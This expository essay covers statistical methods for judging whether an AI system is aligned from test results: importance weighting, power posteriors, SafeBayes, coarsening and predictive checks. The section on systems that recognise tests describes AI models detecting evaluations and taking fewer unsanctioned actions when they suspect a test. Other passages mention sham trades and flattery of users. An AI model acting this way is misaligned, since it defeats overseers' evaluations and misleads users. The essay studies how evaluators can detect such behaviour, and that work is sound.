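Sometimes an evaluator knows what mix of tasks the system will meet in use. Suppose the stress evaluator learns that only 5% of tasks in deployment will involve goal conflict. She can keep her results and give each one a weight:

$$w(c) = \frac{\text{share of context } c \text{ in deployment}}{\text{share of context } c \text{ in the tests}}$$

An ordinary test gets a weight of 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, and a goal-conflict test gets 0.05/0.80 = 0.0625. She multiplies each test's log likelihood ratio by its weight and adds the results. Her 40 ordinary tests then count as 190 and her 160 goal-conflict tests as 10, the same numbers as in the everyday suite. The weighted log odds average +26.6, so the two evaluators now agree.

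This method is called importance weighting. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed that this ratio is the best weight for a misspecified statistical model when there is plenty of data. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) explains why. Unweighted maximum likelihood finds the KL-closest hypothesis for the situations in the sample, while the weighted version finds the KL-closest one for the situations the analyst cares about. If the list contains a true hypothesis, both lead to it and the weights aren't needed.

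The weights make the result much noisier. The stress evaluator has only 40 ordinary tests, and each extra unsanctioned action among them lowers the weighted log odds by 15 nats. In about one run in 22, she'll see three or more such actions, and the weighted evidence will then favour "misaligned". A common rule of thumb, (Σw)²/Σw², estimates that her weighted tests are equivalent to about 44 unweighted tests instead of 200.

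One compromise, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also traces to Shimodaira, is to raise the weights to a power λ between 0 and 1. With λ = ½, the weights become 2.18 and 0.25, and the 200 tests are equivalent to about 81 unweighted ones. But goal-conflict tests then make up 31% of the total weight instead of 5%, so the evaluator accepts some bias to reduce noise. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) averages the estimates from several degrees of weighting, using the data to set how much each estimate counts. Its theory covers only linear prediction with squared error, so it would need to be extended before it could apply to hypotheses like "aligned" and "misaligned".

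An evaluator can also use more flexible hypotheses. Gogolashvili and colleagues show that weights can matter even for very flexible models if they are misspecified, but matter less as the model gets closer to the truth. An evaluator who estimates separate rates for ordinary and goal-conflict tasks can calculate the overall rate for any mix of the two. I prefer this to a weighted choice between two labels, because whoever deploys the system may not know the mix in advance either.

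No weighting can make up for situations missing from the tests. If a suite has no goal-conflict tests but 5% of deployment tasks involve goal conflict, the formula for the weight divides by zero. The theory therefore requires the tests to cover everything that can happen in deployment, a condition that *Stratified Learning* (2021) also lists. No reweighting of the main runs in *CoffeeBench* could have predicted the sham trades that appeared once the researchers set a revenue target.

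### Systems that recognise tests

Importance weighting also assumes that the system behaves the same way in a given situation whether or not the situation is a test. This assumption fails if the system can recognise tests and behaves differently in them.

*Propensity Inference* used GPT-5 to check the written reasoning of AI systems, where it was readable, for signs that they suspected a test or an artificial scenario without being prompted. In a random subset of transcripts, GPT-5 found at least some suspicion in 30% of those from Claude Opus 4.5, though the share ranged from 2% to 69% between environments. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the overall share was about 46%. The positive results for systems from other developers turned out to be mistaken or ambiguous. These systems date from 2025, so the figures may not apply to newer ones.

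It was hard to predict what would make a system suspicious. The researchers expected the long, explicit discussions of goal conflict and threats to have large effects, but these at most roughly doubled the odds of suspicion. Less conspicuous cues about human oversight mattered about as much. The researchers considered measuring whether suspicion changed the rate of unsanctioned actions, but their data couldn't provide strong evidence either way.

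Recognition could matter a great deal even so. Suppose the system in the two-context example takes unsanctioned actions on 12% of goal-conflict tasks when it thinks they are real and on 1% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 70% of tests, the observed rate is

$$0.3 \times 12\% + 0.7 \times 1\% = 4.3\%$$

That is below the break-even rate of 6.6%, so "aligned" would win even if every test involved goal conflict. Weighting by context wouldn't help, because the tests and the deployment tasks would have the same label. The evaluator could discard transcripts in which the system mentions a test, but she would still miss cases where it recognises a test without writing that down.

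### Letting beliefs choose the next test

So far, each evaluator has fixed her suite in advance. Since testing is expensive, she may instead want to choose each test in the light of the results so far. In Bayesian adaptive design, she chooses the test t with the largest expected information gain:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(H \mid y, t)}{P(H)}\right]$$

where y is the result of the test. The expectation averages over hypotheses and results using her current beliefs, so if every hypothesis on her list is false, she also has a false picture of which tests are informative.

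In the two-context example, expected information gain doesn't help her choose between ordinary and goal-conflict tests. "Aligned" and "misaligned" each predict a single rate for both kinds of task, so the expected gain is the same for either test. But running only ordinary tests would make her certain of "aligned", and running only goal-conflict tests would make her certain of "misaligned".

Sloman and colleagues tested a case where adaptive design does favour some observations over others. They simulated 1,000 experiments of 100 observations each, with data from a quadratic curve. When the analyst's model allowed for a quadratic curve, adaptive choices led to good forecasts faster than random ones, but when it allowed only straight lines, adaptive choices led to worse forecasts. The researchers call this active learning bias, and it was more severe when the best straight line was further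 from the true curve.

The same bias appeared in a simulated psychology experiment. The simulated people chose between gambles according to cumulative prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities and losses, but the analyst assumed they followed expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. Questions chosen adaptively again produced worse forecasts than questions chosen at random.

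Assuming more noise in the statistical model reduced the bias in both settings. In the curve-fitting experiments, a tenfold increase in the assumed noise removed the bias, even when the researchers kept the inputs chosen under the original noise assumption. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from the vaguer forecasts, not from a better choice of inputs. Sloman and colleagues also suggest adding exploratory trials. Both remedies reduce the speed that makes adaptive testing attractive.

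Unrepresentative tests may not be the only source of error. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) identifies a separate effect, error (de-)amplification, and proposes a rule for choosing tests that accounts for it.

### Berk–Nash equilibrium

An evaluator's beliefs can also affect the tests through her ordinary decisions, such as how closely to watch a system. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) study people who learn from the results of their own actions while using a misspecified model. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, a person's behaviour is the best available given her beliefs, and she puts all her probability on the hypotheses that are KL-closest to the truth for the data her behaviour produces. The shares g(c) in the formula at the start of this section then depend on what she believes. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles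 down, it settles into such an equilibrium.

In one of their examples, an instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises him, and then watches him perform again. The two performances are independent, so her comments have no effect. But she doesn't allow for regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good or bad result to be followed by a more average one. She mostly criticises bad performances, which tend to be followed by better ones, and praises good performances, which tend to be followed by worse ones. She therefore concludes that criticism helps and praise harms.

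The size of the error depends on her policy. If she praises every above-average performance and criticises the rest, she'll conclude that criticism raises the next performance by 0.8 standard deviations and praise lowers it by 0.8. If she instead praises only performances more than one standard deviation above average, the figures become 0.29 and 1.53. Although she keeps trying both kinds of comment, she never discovers that neither affects performance.

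*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI systems as learners. On this account, a system might flatter users because it cannot tell approval from accuracy, and the feedback on its flattery then supports the same mistaken view. The account assumes that the system holds beliefs and acts optimally on them, which is itself a strong hypothesis about the system.

An evaluator's choice of tests can likewise keep her believing a false hypothesis. Suppose she uses the everyday suite when she thinks "aligned" is more probable and the stress suite when she thinks "misaligned" is. "Aligned" is closer to the truth on the everyday suite and "misaligned" is closer on the stress suite, so she keeps believing whichever she already favours. Both outcomes are Berk–Nash equilibria for the same system, and a few early results may determine which one she ends up in.

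The opposite policy is to use the stress suite on systems she trusts and the everyday suite on systems she suspects. Then each belief leads to tests that undermine it, and she keeps changing her mind. In the long run, about 46% of her tests will involve goal conflict, the mix at which neither hypothesis has an advantage. Fixing the mix before she starts would stop her beliefs from influencing the tests, but she would still have to choose the mix.

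## Does giving the data less weight repair the update?

After 200 tests each, the everyday suite gave odds of 350 billion to 1 for "aligned" and the stress suite gave odds of 2.3 billion to 1 for "misaligned". Even someone who doesn't know which mix of tests is right may feel that 200 tests shouldn't make anybody that sure. A popular remedy in statistics is to keep Bayes' rule but give the data less weight.

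### The power posterior

To get a power posterior, you raise the likelihood to a power η before applying Bayes' rule:

$$P_\eta(H \mid E) \propto P(E \mid H)^{\eta}\,P(H)$$

An exponent η of 1 on the likelihood gives the ordinary posterior, and an exponent of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. Jewson lists "tempered" and "fractional" posterior as other names for the result. Exponents above 1 are possible, but most of the interest is in exponents below 1, which are meant to protect against overconfidence. Statisticians call η the learning rate, but it is unrelated to the learning rate in neural network training.

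With two hypotheses, the exponent simply multiplies the evidence:

$$\text{posterior log odds} = \text{prior log odds} + \eta \sum_i \ln \frac{P(E_i \mid A)}{P(E_i \mid M)}$$

At an exponent of 0.1, ten observations count as one. This example starts from even odds and uses the 200 ordinary tests with 4 unsanctioned actions, which add up to 29.8 nats for "aligned".

| Exponent | Log odds of "aligned" | Odds | Posterior |
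|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.8 | 8.6 trillion to 1 | almost exactly 100% |
| 0.1 | 2.98 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 1.3 to 1 | 57% |

The exponent shrinks the log odds but can't change their sign. If the observer starts at even odds, "aligned" wins these 200 tests at every exponent above zero, and "misaligned" wins the stress suite at every exponent above zero. Tempering therefore limits how confident each evaluator becomes without bringing either of them round to the other's view. (The winner can change if the priors are unequal. An observer who starts with 10% on "aligned" will still favour "misaligned" after the 200 tests if her exponent is below about 0.07. But that happens because her prior now outweighs the evidence, and the prior may be no better than the evidence.)

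A fixed exponent also only delays certainty. At 0.1, the observer gets back to 8.6 trillion to 1 after 2,000 tests instead of 200.

### Bayes' rule as a trade-off

An exponent looks like cheating, because Bayes' rule follows from the axioms of probability and the version with an exponent doesn't. Bissiri and colleagues give a derivation with room for it. They treat a posterior as the solution to a minimisation problem. Out of all the ways ν of spreading probability over the hypotheses, the observer picks the one that minimises

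$$\sum_H \nu(H)\,\big[-\ln P(E \mid H)\big] \;+\; \mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \text{prior})$$

The first term is the average log loss of the hypotheses, weighted by ν. The second is a penalty for moving away from the prior. The solution is the ordinary posterior.

Over the 200 tests, "aligned" has a total log loss of 20.4 nats and "misaligned" has one of 50.2. An observer who stays at 50% has the average log loss, 35.3, and no penalty for moving from 50%. If she puts everything on "aligned", her log loss is 20.4 and the penalty is ln 2, or 0.7. The penalty is so small compared with the difference in log loss that the best choice is very close to certainty. An exponent of 0.1 reduces the log losses to 2.0 and 5.0 but leaves the penalty unchanged. The penalty now matters, and the best choice is 95% on "aligned".

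Bissiri and colleagues choose KL divergence for the second term because they require coherence, meaning that updating on the first hundred tests and then on the second hundred gives the same result as updating on all 200 at once. They prove that, within a broad class of penalties, only KL divergence guarantees this.

The argument doesn't require a true hypothesis. Its target is the hypothesis with the smallest expected log loss, which is the one closest in KL divergence to the true distribution, and the prior expresses beliefs about which hypothesis that is. If the list contains the true hypothesis, that hypothesis is the target. Bissiri and colleagues conclude that it no longer matters whether a problem is M-closed (the list contains the truth) or M-open (it doesn't).

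This improves on continuing with Bayes' rule, but only conditionally. Jewson says the posterior remains valid if one agrees that the sum measures how suitable a set of beliefs is. In particular, the observer has to accept an exchange rate between a nat of log loss and a nat of movement away from the prior. Probability theory sets that rate at 1 when one of the hypotheses is true. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) describes the exponent as "part of the decision specification" when none is true, and separates posteriors that express beliefs from posteriors that only serve a decision.

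No single exponent turns the power posterior into the probability that a hypothesis is closest to the truth, so an observer can't report one as the other. After 62 unsanctioned actions in 1,000 tests, an observer who began by treating all rates as equally probable was 69% confident that "aligned" was closer to the truth than "misaligned". The power posterior matches that figure if the exponent is 0.057. After 4 unsanctioned actions in 200 tests, she would be 99.8% confident, and the exponent would have to be 0.20.

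### Replacing the log loss

The trade-off still makes sense if the observer replaces the log loss with another loss. For example, Bissiri and colleagues use the distance between a guess and each observation to learn about a median, without any hypothesis about the rest of the distribution. They also allow information that has no probability, such as an expert's remark that some quantity is close to zero.

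A new loss function, unlike an exponent on the likelihood, can change which hypothesis the observer favours. On ordinary tasks, Bayes' rule led her to favour "misaligned" over the hypothesis of one unsanctioned action in a million tasks, although the 20% rate that "misaligned" predicts is much further from the real rate of 2%. Suppose she instead scores each forecast by its squared error, counting an unsanctioned action as 1 and a clean observation as 0. Over the 200 tests, the one-in-a-million hypothesis has a total loss of 4.0 and "misaligned" has 10.4. Starting from even odds, she ends at e^6.4, or about 600 to 1, in favour of the one-in-a-million hypothesis, which is the one a company with a 5% limit would want her to use.

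The figure of 600 means very little, though, because squared errors have no natural unit. She could just as well have multiplied them all by ten and reported odds of e^64. Jewson points out that multiplying any loss by a constant leaves the target unchanged but changes the stated uncertainty. An observer who gives up the log loss therefore has even more need to choose an exponent than one who keeps it.

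She also has to find a loss that she can estimate reliably from the data. If she compared "sloppy" with "dangerous" by the squared error of their damage forecasts, "dangerous" would do better on average, as someone worried about severe actions would want. But about 37% of runs of 1,000 tasks contain no severe action, and in those runs "sloppy" would win.

### A regression spoiled by easy points

In the best-known example supporting a smaller exponent, the ordinary posterior goes wrong even though a good hypothesis is on the list. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) tossed a fair coin to decide how to generate each pair of numbers, X and Y. On heads, they drew X at random between −1 and 1 and set Y to random noise around zero. On tails, they set both X and Y to exactly zero.

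The analyst knows none of this and fits polynomial curves of every degree from 0 to 50. Her hypotheses all assume that the noise around the curve is equally large everywhere, which is false because half of the points have no noise. But the right curve, a flat line at zero, is on her list and has a good share of the prior. The KL-closest hypothesis is this line with a noise variance half that of the noisy points.

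Ordinary Bayesian updating did badly when the data included the tails points, even though those points lie exactly on the right curve. With 100 points, about half of them tails, the posterior's average curve wiggled far from zero. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to polynomials of higher and higher degree. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the tails points, ordinary updating did very well. Keeping them in but using an exponent of about 0.4 gave good results too. Cross-validation and the Akaike information criterion, two standard alternatives to Bayesian model choice, also had serious trouble with this kind of data.

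The result conflicts with the usual expectation that the posterior ends up near the KL-closest hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen's rich list of curves appears to violate the conditions of the theorems behind that expectation. In a variant with a single large model, the posterior did recover, but it needed far more data than it would have needed with a correct model. Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to determine whether anything similar happens in real data.

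### When a mixture beats all its members

Van Ommen (2015) explains in his thesis, *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified*, why the wiggly curves were useful. A Bayesian forecast averages over the hypotheses, weighted by the posterior. If many curves pass close to zero at X = 0 and disagree elsewhere, their average is a confident forecast at X = 0 and a vaguer one everywhere else. That suits data with no noise there. No single hypothesis on the list can make such a forecast, because each has the same noise at every X.

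The mixture can therefore have a lower log loss than the best single hypothesis, even though every curve in it is poor. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. In one run, after about 90 observations, the mixture led the best single hypothesis by a margin that would have had a probability below e^−30 if the model and prior had been right.

This is fine for an analyst who only wants a low log loss, and van Ommen recommends ordinary Bayesian updating for that purpose. It does damage when she wants something else from the posterior, such as the curve. In the main experiment, the squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis until she had around 100 observations.

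The two-context example shows a mild form of the same effect. A mixture with 73% of its weight on "aligned" forecasts a rate of 6.2%, which neither hypothesis forecasts alone. With only two hypotheses, the posterior soon concentrates on one of them, but with an unlimited number of curves it can stay spread out for a long time.

### Why a smaller exponent works there

A smaller exponent improves the regression because the analyst is comparing families of hypotheses. A family's posterior probability depends on the average likelihood of its members, and raising likelihoods to a power before averaging can change which family has the larger average.

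Suppose a simple family contains one hypothesis and a complex family contains ten equally probable ones. One of the ten happens to fit the data well, with a likelihood 100 times that of the simple hypothesis, and the other nine have likelihoods of practically zero. The complex family's average likelihood is then 10 times the simple family's, so even prior odds become 10 to 1 in its favour. With an exponent of 0.4, the factor of 100 shrinks to 100^0.4 = 6.3, the average falls to 0.63 times the simple family's, and the odds become 1.6 to 1 in favour of the simple family. The exponent reduces the complex family's gain from the one hypothesis that fits, but the family still has to divide its prior among all ten.

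A bad hypothesis is more likely to fit the data well by chance when all the hypotheses are false. Van Ommen compares the hypotheses that a coin lands heads 20% or 80% of the time. If the real rate is 80%, the posterior favours the 20% hypothesis after 50 tosses about 2 times in 100,000. If the real rate is 60%, this happens about 1 time in 10. With two hypotheses, more tosses solve the problem, but with many, there is a good chance that some bad hypothesis is ahead at any given moment.

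An exponent is also small enough only below a certain threshold, as Wu and Martin (2020) explain in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*. The likelihood ratio of any rival to a true hypothesis is at most 1 on average, but the average can be higher if the hypothesis is only the closest to the truth. On ordinary tasks, the likelihood ratio of "misaligned" to "aligned" is 20 on 2% of tests and 0.81 on the rest, which averages 1.19 even though "aligned" is closer to the truth. Raising the ratio to a power below about 0.67 brings the average under 1. The power posterior then behaves like an ordinary posterior in a corrected model where the closest hypothesis is true, so if the observer starts at even odds, the chance that she ends up favouring the worse hypothesis by 100 to 1 or more is below 1%.

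Giving the data less weight doesn't help the two evaluators, because each already favours the hypothesis that is closer to the truth on her own suite. The regression improves because its list contains the right curve and the wrong curves have only a temporary advantage on the data. At the mix of tests where "aligned" and "misaligned" are equally wrong, the threshold drops to zero, so the guarantee holds only for an observer who ignores the data altogether.

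### SafeBayes

The threshold depends on the real distribution, which the analyst doesn't know. Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm estimates a suitable exponent from the data:

1. List some candidate exponents between 0 and 1.
2. For one candidate η, go through the observations in order. Before each one, calculate the power posterior from the earlier observations only.
3. When the observation arrives, work out the log loss of every hypothesis and average these losses using that power posterior.
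4. Add up the averages over all the observations.
5. Repeat for the other candidates and keep the exponent with the smallest total.

In symbols, the total for one candidate is

$$L(\eta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_H P_\eta(H \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\,\big[-\ln P(y_i \mid H)\big]$$

Step 3 differs from ordinary Bayesian forecasting, which averages the hypotheses' probabilities before taking the log loss. SafeBayes averages their log losses instead, which gives the expected loss from picking one hypothesis at random from the posterior and forecasting with it. Suppose "aligned" and "misaligned" have equal weight and the system takes an unsanctioned action. Averaging their probabilities gives that action a probability of 10.5%, so the log loss is 2.25 nats. Averaging their log losses gives 3.11 nats. The difference, 0.85 nats, is the mixability gap.

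A forecaster who has to pick one hypothesis can't gain from mixing several, and on average she can't beat the best one on the list. A small total loss therefore means that the posterior was mostly on hypotheses that are good individually. In Grünwald and van Ommen's regressions, SafeBayes did far better than ordinary updating when the model was wrong and hardly worse when it was right, although one of the four versions they tried was uncompetitive. They also tried what they call a Bayesian's first instinct, treating the exponent as one more unknown with its own prior, but this didn't lower the data's weight nearly enough.

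Van Ommen says that SafeBayes selects an exponent well below 1 only if the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate. In the two-context example, the posterior does concentrate, on "aligned". Suppose the 4 unsanctioned actions come at tests 50, 100, 150 and 200. At an exponent of 1, the total log loss is 0.75 nats higher than if the observer had used "aligned" from the start. At 0.1, it is 6.7 nats higher, because she keeps giving some weight to "misaligned". SafeBayes would therefore choose 1 and leave the odds at 8.6 trillion to 1.

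### Coarsened posteriors

If the observer wants less certainty in a case like this, she has to say how wrong she thinks her hypotheses are. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, give her a way to do this. They suppose that one of the hypotheses produced ideal data and that the recorded data are a slightly corrupted copy. Their coarsened posterior conditions on the recorded data being close to the ideal data, rather than identical to them as in ordinary updating.

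Miller and Dunson measure closeness by the KL divergence between the proportions in the recorded data and those in the ideal data. Since nobody knows how large the corruption is, they give its upper limit an exponential prior with mean 1/α. The result is approximately a power posterior with the exponent

$$\eta = \frac{1}{1 + n/\alpha} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + n}$$

This exponent shrinks as the number of tests n grows. The data count as ηn tests, which is close to n when n is small but never exceeds α, so the observer's confidence grows at first and then levels off.

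Their simplest example is a coin that may or may not be fair. Suppose the analyst is willing to overlook errors of about 2 percentage points in the recorded share of heads, which corresponds to α = 1,250. If corrupted records show 51% heads, ordinary updating eventually leads her to reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair, while the coarsened posterior still favours it however many tosses she records. If the records show 56% heads, both lead her to reject it.

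When a model that assumed bell-shaped groups was fitted to data from two lopsided groups, the standard posterior kept adding groups as the data grew, whereas the coarsened posterior settled on two.

With α = 50 for the AI system, the average limit on the corruption is 0.02 nats, roughly enough to turn a rate of 1% into one of 3.5%. The 200 ordinary tests get an exponent of 0.2 and count as 40, so the odds for "aligned" are about 390 to 1. If the observer continues testing and the rate stays at 2%, her log odds approach 50 × 0.1489 = 7.4, which limits the odds to about 1,700 to 1 however many tests she runs.

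The same α brings the everyday evaluator down to about 200 to 1 for "aligned" and the stress evaluator to about 75 to 1 for "misaligned". They still disagree, but each gives the other's conclusion a small but real chance of being right. An ordinary Bayesian at 350 billion to 1 would hardly change their view on learning of another evaluator's 75 to 1.

Miller and Dunson mainly worry that a coarsened posterior may be less concentrated than one would like. Suppose the observer runs 100,000 tests and finds a rate of 6.2%. She can be practically certain that the real rate is below the break-even point of 6.64%, and therefore that "aligned" is KL-closer than "misaligned". Yet coarsening with α = 50 gives "aligned" a probability of only 67%. Coarsening is a way to judge which hypothesis could have produced the ideal data before a small corruption, rather than which is KL-closer, and neither 1% nor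 20% is a small corruption away from 6.2%.

To choose α, the observer has to judge how false the hypotheses are, which she may not be able to do. The 200 tests give her no reason to use 50 instead of 500, and using 500 would give odds of about 1.7 billion to 1.

### Choosing an exponent to fix the width

The exponent is easier to choose when the observer is estimating a rate. She ran each of the 100 goal-conflict tasks ten times, and all ten runs of a task turned out alike, so treating the 1,000 runs as independent made her posterior too narrow. In large samples, an exponent η divides the posterior's variance by η. The exponent that corrects the width is therefore the curvature of the log likelihood divided by the variance of its slope, which is 95/947, or about 0.1. This makes sense because ten runs of a task carry only as much information as one.

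Real cases are more complicated, and statisticians have proposed many rules for choosing the exponent that sets the data's weight. Wu and Martin compare SafeBayes with three others published between 2017 and 2019. Holmes and Walker match the information gained from the data to what the analyst would expect to gain if the model were right. Lyddon and colleagues match the spread of the posterior to the spread of estimates from randomly reweighted data. Syring and Martin resample the data and search for the exponent at which 95% intervals contain the best-fitting value 95% of the time.

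Wu and Martin find that the last of these tends to give the most accurate intervals. Martin helped develop that method, and it is designed to give accurate intervals, so the comparison wasn't quite neutral. In some of their examples, the misspecification was too severe for any of the four methods to handle.

More recent proposals aim for a similar result with less computing. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (Onizuka, 2026) derives a formula that needs only estimates of the curvature and the slope's variance. With one parameter, it agrees with the rule of Lyddon and colleagues, so both would give an exponent of 0.1 here. With several parameters, one version of the formula never gives a larger exponent than theirs, which can make the intervals wider and overconfidence less likely.

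In *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching*, Tanaka (2026) calculates a trial posterior, uses it to estimate how much the answer would vary between samples, then adjusts the exponent and calculates the posterior once more. In Tanaka's simulations, Syring and Martin's method typically needed between 1,000 and 10,000 posterior calculations to produce intervals of similar length. Tanaka's intervals contained the right value close to 95% of the time in most cases, but less often in small samples for one of the three kinds of problem.

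Tanaka sets the exponent for one chosen quantity, because one exponent can't always suit several. If the observer runs every ordinary task once and every goal-conflict task ten times, the rate for ordinary tasks needs an exponent of 1 and the rate for goal-conflict tasks needs 0.1. Tamano and Tomo (2025), in *Location-Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors*, state that in general a single exponent can match the whole pattern of uncertainty only if the slope's covariance matrix is proportional to the curvature matrix. They prefer to take any power posterior and then stretch it to the right shape. In large samples, the choice of exponent then no longer affects the stated uncertainty.

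Zafar and Nicholls (2024) proposed choosing the smallest exponent at which the fitted model passes a posterior predictive check, which compares the real data with data simulated from the model. They reported promising results for a model of how words change their meanings. However, Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, proves that their check provides no information about the exponent in a basic class of models, straight-line regressions with bell-shaped noise and the usual uninformative priors.

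If the analyst knows the size of the noise, the exponent changes how widely the posterior spreads but not where its centre lies, so the real data fit the centre equally well at every exponent. Each simulated dataset is compared with the line that generated it, so its fit doesn't depend on the exponent either. The check therefore passes at every exponent or at none. If the analyst has to estimate the noise, the result of the check depends on the exponent but no longer on the data, so she could look up the exponent before collecting any data.

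In Le's simulations, the rule selected the smallest available exponent, 0.1, and intervals meant to contain 90% of new observations contained 97% to 99%. These intervals were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from an exponent of 1. The exact result no longer holds with informative priors or other kinds of noise, though Le warns that this alone doesn't make the check reliable.

An observer whose only hypotheses are "aligned" and "misaligned" can't use the rules that correct an interval's width, because two fixed hypotheses have no interval to widen. She can either use SafeBayes, which would set α to 1, or choose α by her own judgment.

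### How little the forecasts change

Choosing the exponent that forecasts best often fails, as McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) show in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*. Once the exponent exceeds a certain threshold, the power posterior's forecasts are indistinguishable from those of the single best-fitting parameter value. The threshold appears to shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so with enough data almost any exponent gives the same forecasts, and the best one is not well defined.

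If the observer starts with all rates equally probable and sees 4 unsanctioned actions in 200 tests on ordinary tasks, she forecasts a rate of 2.5% at an exponent of 1 and 6.4% at 0.1, because the smaller exponent gives her prior more influence. With 400 in 20,000, the forecasts are 2.00% and 2.05%. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2023), in *Asymptotics for power posterior mean estimation*, prove that in large samples the average of the power posterior agrees with the maximum likelihood estimate, whatever the fixed exponent. They conclude that tempering may make the posterior as a whole more robust, but not its average.

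These results are compatible with Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, where the exponent made a large difference to the forecasts. McLatchie and colleagues' key condition is that the posterior concentrates, and the regression went wrong because its posterior did not. An exponent can improve forecasts while the posterior is still spread over many hypotheses, but once the posterior has narrowed, the exponent mostly affects the stated uncertainty.

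With the two labels, tempering can bring the forecast close to the real rate of 2%, but only at certain sample sizes. After the 200 ordinary tests, an exponent of 0.1 gives a posterior of 95% and a forecast of 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.9%, while the ordinary posterior forecasts 1.0%. After 2,000 tests, the exponent of 0.1 also gives 1.0%. With α = 50, the coarsened forecast settles at 1.01%, about half the real rate.

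## How can one find out that all the rival accounts are wrong?

Suppose the observer in the two-context example runs 100 tests of each kind. She sees 2 unsanctioned actions on the ordinary tasks and 12 on the goal-conflict tasks. If she started at even odds, Bayes' rule gives about 10 to 1 for "misaligned", a posterior of 91%.

She would have reached almost the same odds after one unsanctioned action in four tests, which is an unremarkable result if the real rate is 20%. But at that rate, the chance of 14 or fewer in 200 tests is about 1 in 4 million. The posterior odds don't reflect this because they depend only on the difference between the two log scores. When both hypotheses fit badly, both scores are low, and subtracting one from the other cancels whatever they have in common. To find out that both are wrong, she has to compare each one with the data directly.

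### Predictive checks

Statisticians do this with a predictive check:

1. Choose a statistic, which is a number that summarises a dataset, such as the total number of unsanctioned actions.
2. Use the hypothesis to simulate many datasets of the same size as the real one, and calculate the statistic for each.
3. See where the real value falls among the simulated ones. The share of simulated datasets with a value at least as extreme is the predictive p-value.

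A hypothesis with an unknown parameter also needs parameter values to simulate with. In the prior predictive check, which the statistician George Box proposed in 1980, the analyst draws them from the prior. In the posterior predictive check, which Donald Rubin described in 1984 and Gelman, Meng and Stern developed in 1996, she draws them from the posterior. The simulated data then follow

$$p(y^{\text{rep}} \mid y) = \int p(y^{\text{rep}} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta \mid y)\,d\theta$$

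where y is the real dataset, y^rep is a simulated one and θ is the parameter.

The prior and posterior predictive checks can give different results. The textbook page *Bayesian p-values & model checking* has an example with 7 successes in 24 trials and a prior with a mean success rate of 85%. Under that prior, 7 or fewer successes have a probability of about 1 in 2,000, so the model fails the prior predictive check. Updating on the data lowers the estimated rate to 49%, and 9% of datasets simulated from the posterior have 7 or fewer successes, so the posterior check raises little concern. Box's prior predictive check can reveal a bad prior that the posterior check misses, because the posterior check mostly tests whether the model fits the data after the analyst has adjusted it to them.

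"Aligned" and "misaligned" each have a fixed rate, so the two checks are the same for either hypothesis alone. The table shows how far the observer's results are from each prediction, in standard deviations (SD) of the simulated values.

| | Ordinary tasks (2 seen) | Goal-conflict tasks (12 seen) | Total (14 seen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Aligned" predicts | 1 (result 1.0 SD too high) | 1 (11.1 SD too high) | 2 (8.5 SD too high) |
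| "Misaligned" predicts | 20 (4.5 SD too low) | 20 (2.0 SD too low) | 40 (4.6 SD too low) |

The total is enough to reject both hypotheses, but the separate columns are more useful for finding a better one. "Aligned" fits the results well on ordinary tasks and very badly on goal-conflict tasks, while "misaligned" does worse on ordinary tasks. A better hypothesis therefore needs a lower rate for ordinary tasks than for goal-conflict tasks.

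### Statistics that miss the failure

How well the check works depends on which statistic the observer chooses. Suppose the observer checks only whether the system took any unsanctioned action. It did, but this also happens in 87% of the suites simulated from "aligned" and practically all of those simulated from "misaligned", so both hypotheses pass.

She can also go wrong by simulating from the posterior as a whole, using "misaligned" for 91% of the suites and "aligned" for the other 9%. About 91% of the simulated totals are then 14 or higher, so the p-value looks fine. But nearly all the totals are close to either 2 or 40, and only about 1 suite in 10,000 has a total between 10 and 20. A plot of the simulated totals would show this.

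*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2013) describes how some fitted models of social networks produced two kinds of network. Both kinds were very unlike the real networks, but their average matched the real data. Researchers could tell that these models were wrong before anyone had a better one.

A statistic can also fail to show that a model is wrong because the analyst has already fitted the model to it. Suppose the observer drops the rates of 1% and 20% and estimates a single rate for all tasks, starting with every rate equally probable. Her estimate is 7.4%, and the simulated totals average about 15, close to the real 14. They would have matched whatever the system had done, because she fitted the rate to the total. The gap between contexts is a better statistic here. The real data had 10 more unsanctioned actions on goal-conflict tasks than on ordinary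 ones, and fewer than 1% of simulated suites have a gap that large in that direction.

Estimating a separate rate for each context fixes this, but another statistic may still expose a problem. In the earlier case of 100 goal-conflict tasks with ten runs each, the system misbehaves in every run on 12 tasks and never on the other 88. A single rate of 12% matches the total exactly, but it predicts that all ten runs will turn out alike on only about 28 of the tasks, and they do on all 100. The next hypothesis should let the risk vary between tasks.

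### Should checking be the centre of inference?

Gelman and Shalizi argue that to find out what is wrong with a model, an analyst has to step outside it and compare its predictions with the data. They think Bayesian updating is good for working out what follows from a model, but they reject the view that a Bayesian learns by watching the probabilities of rival hypotheses rise and fall. In social science, they say, every model in use is false, and an analyst with a fairly moderate amount of data could reject any of them.

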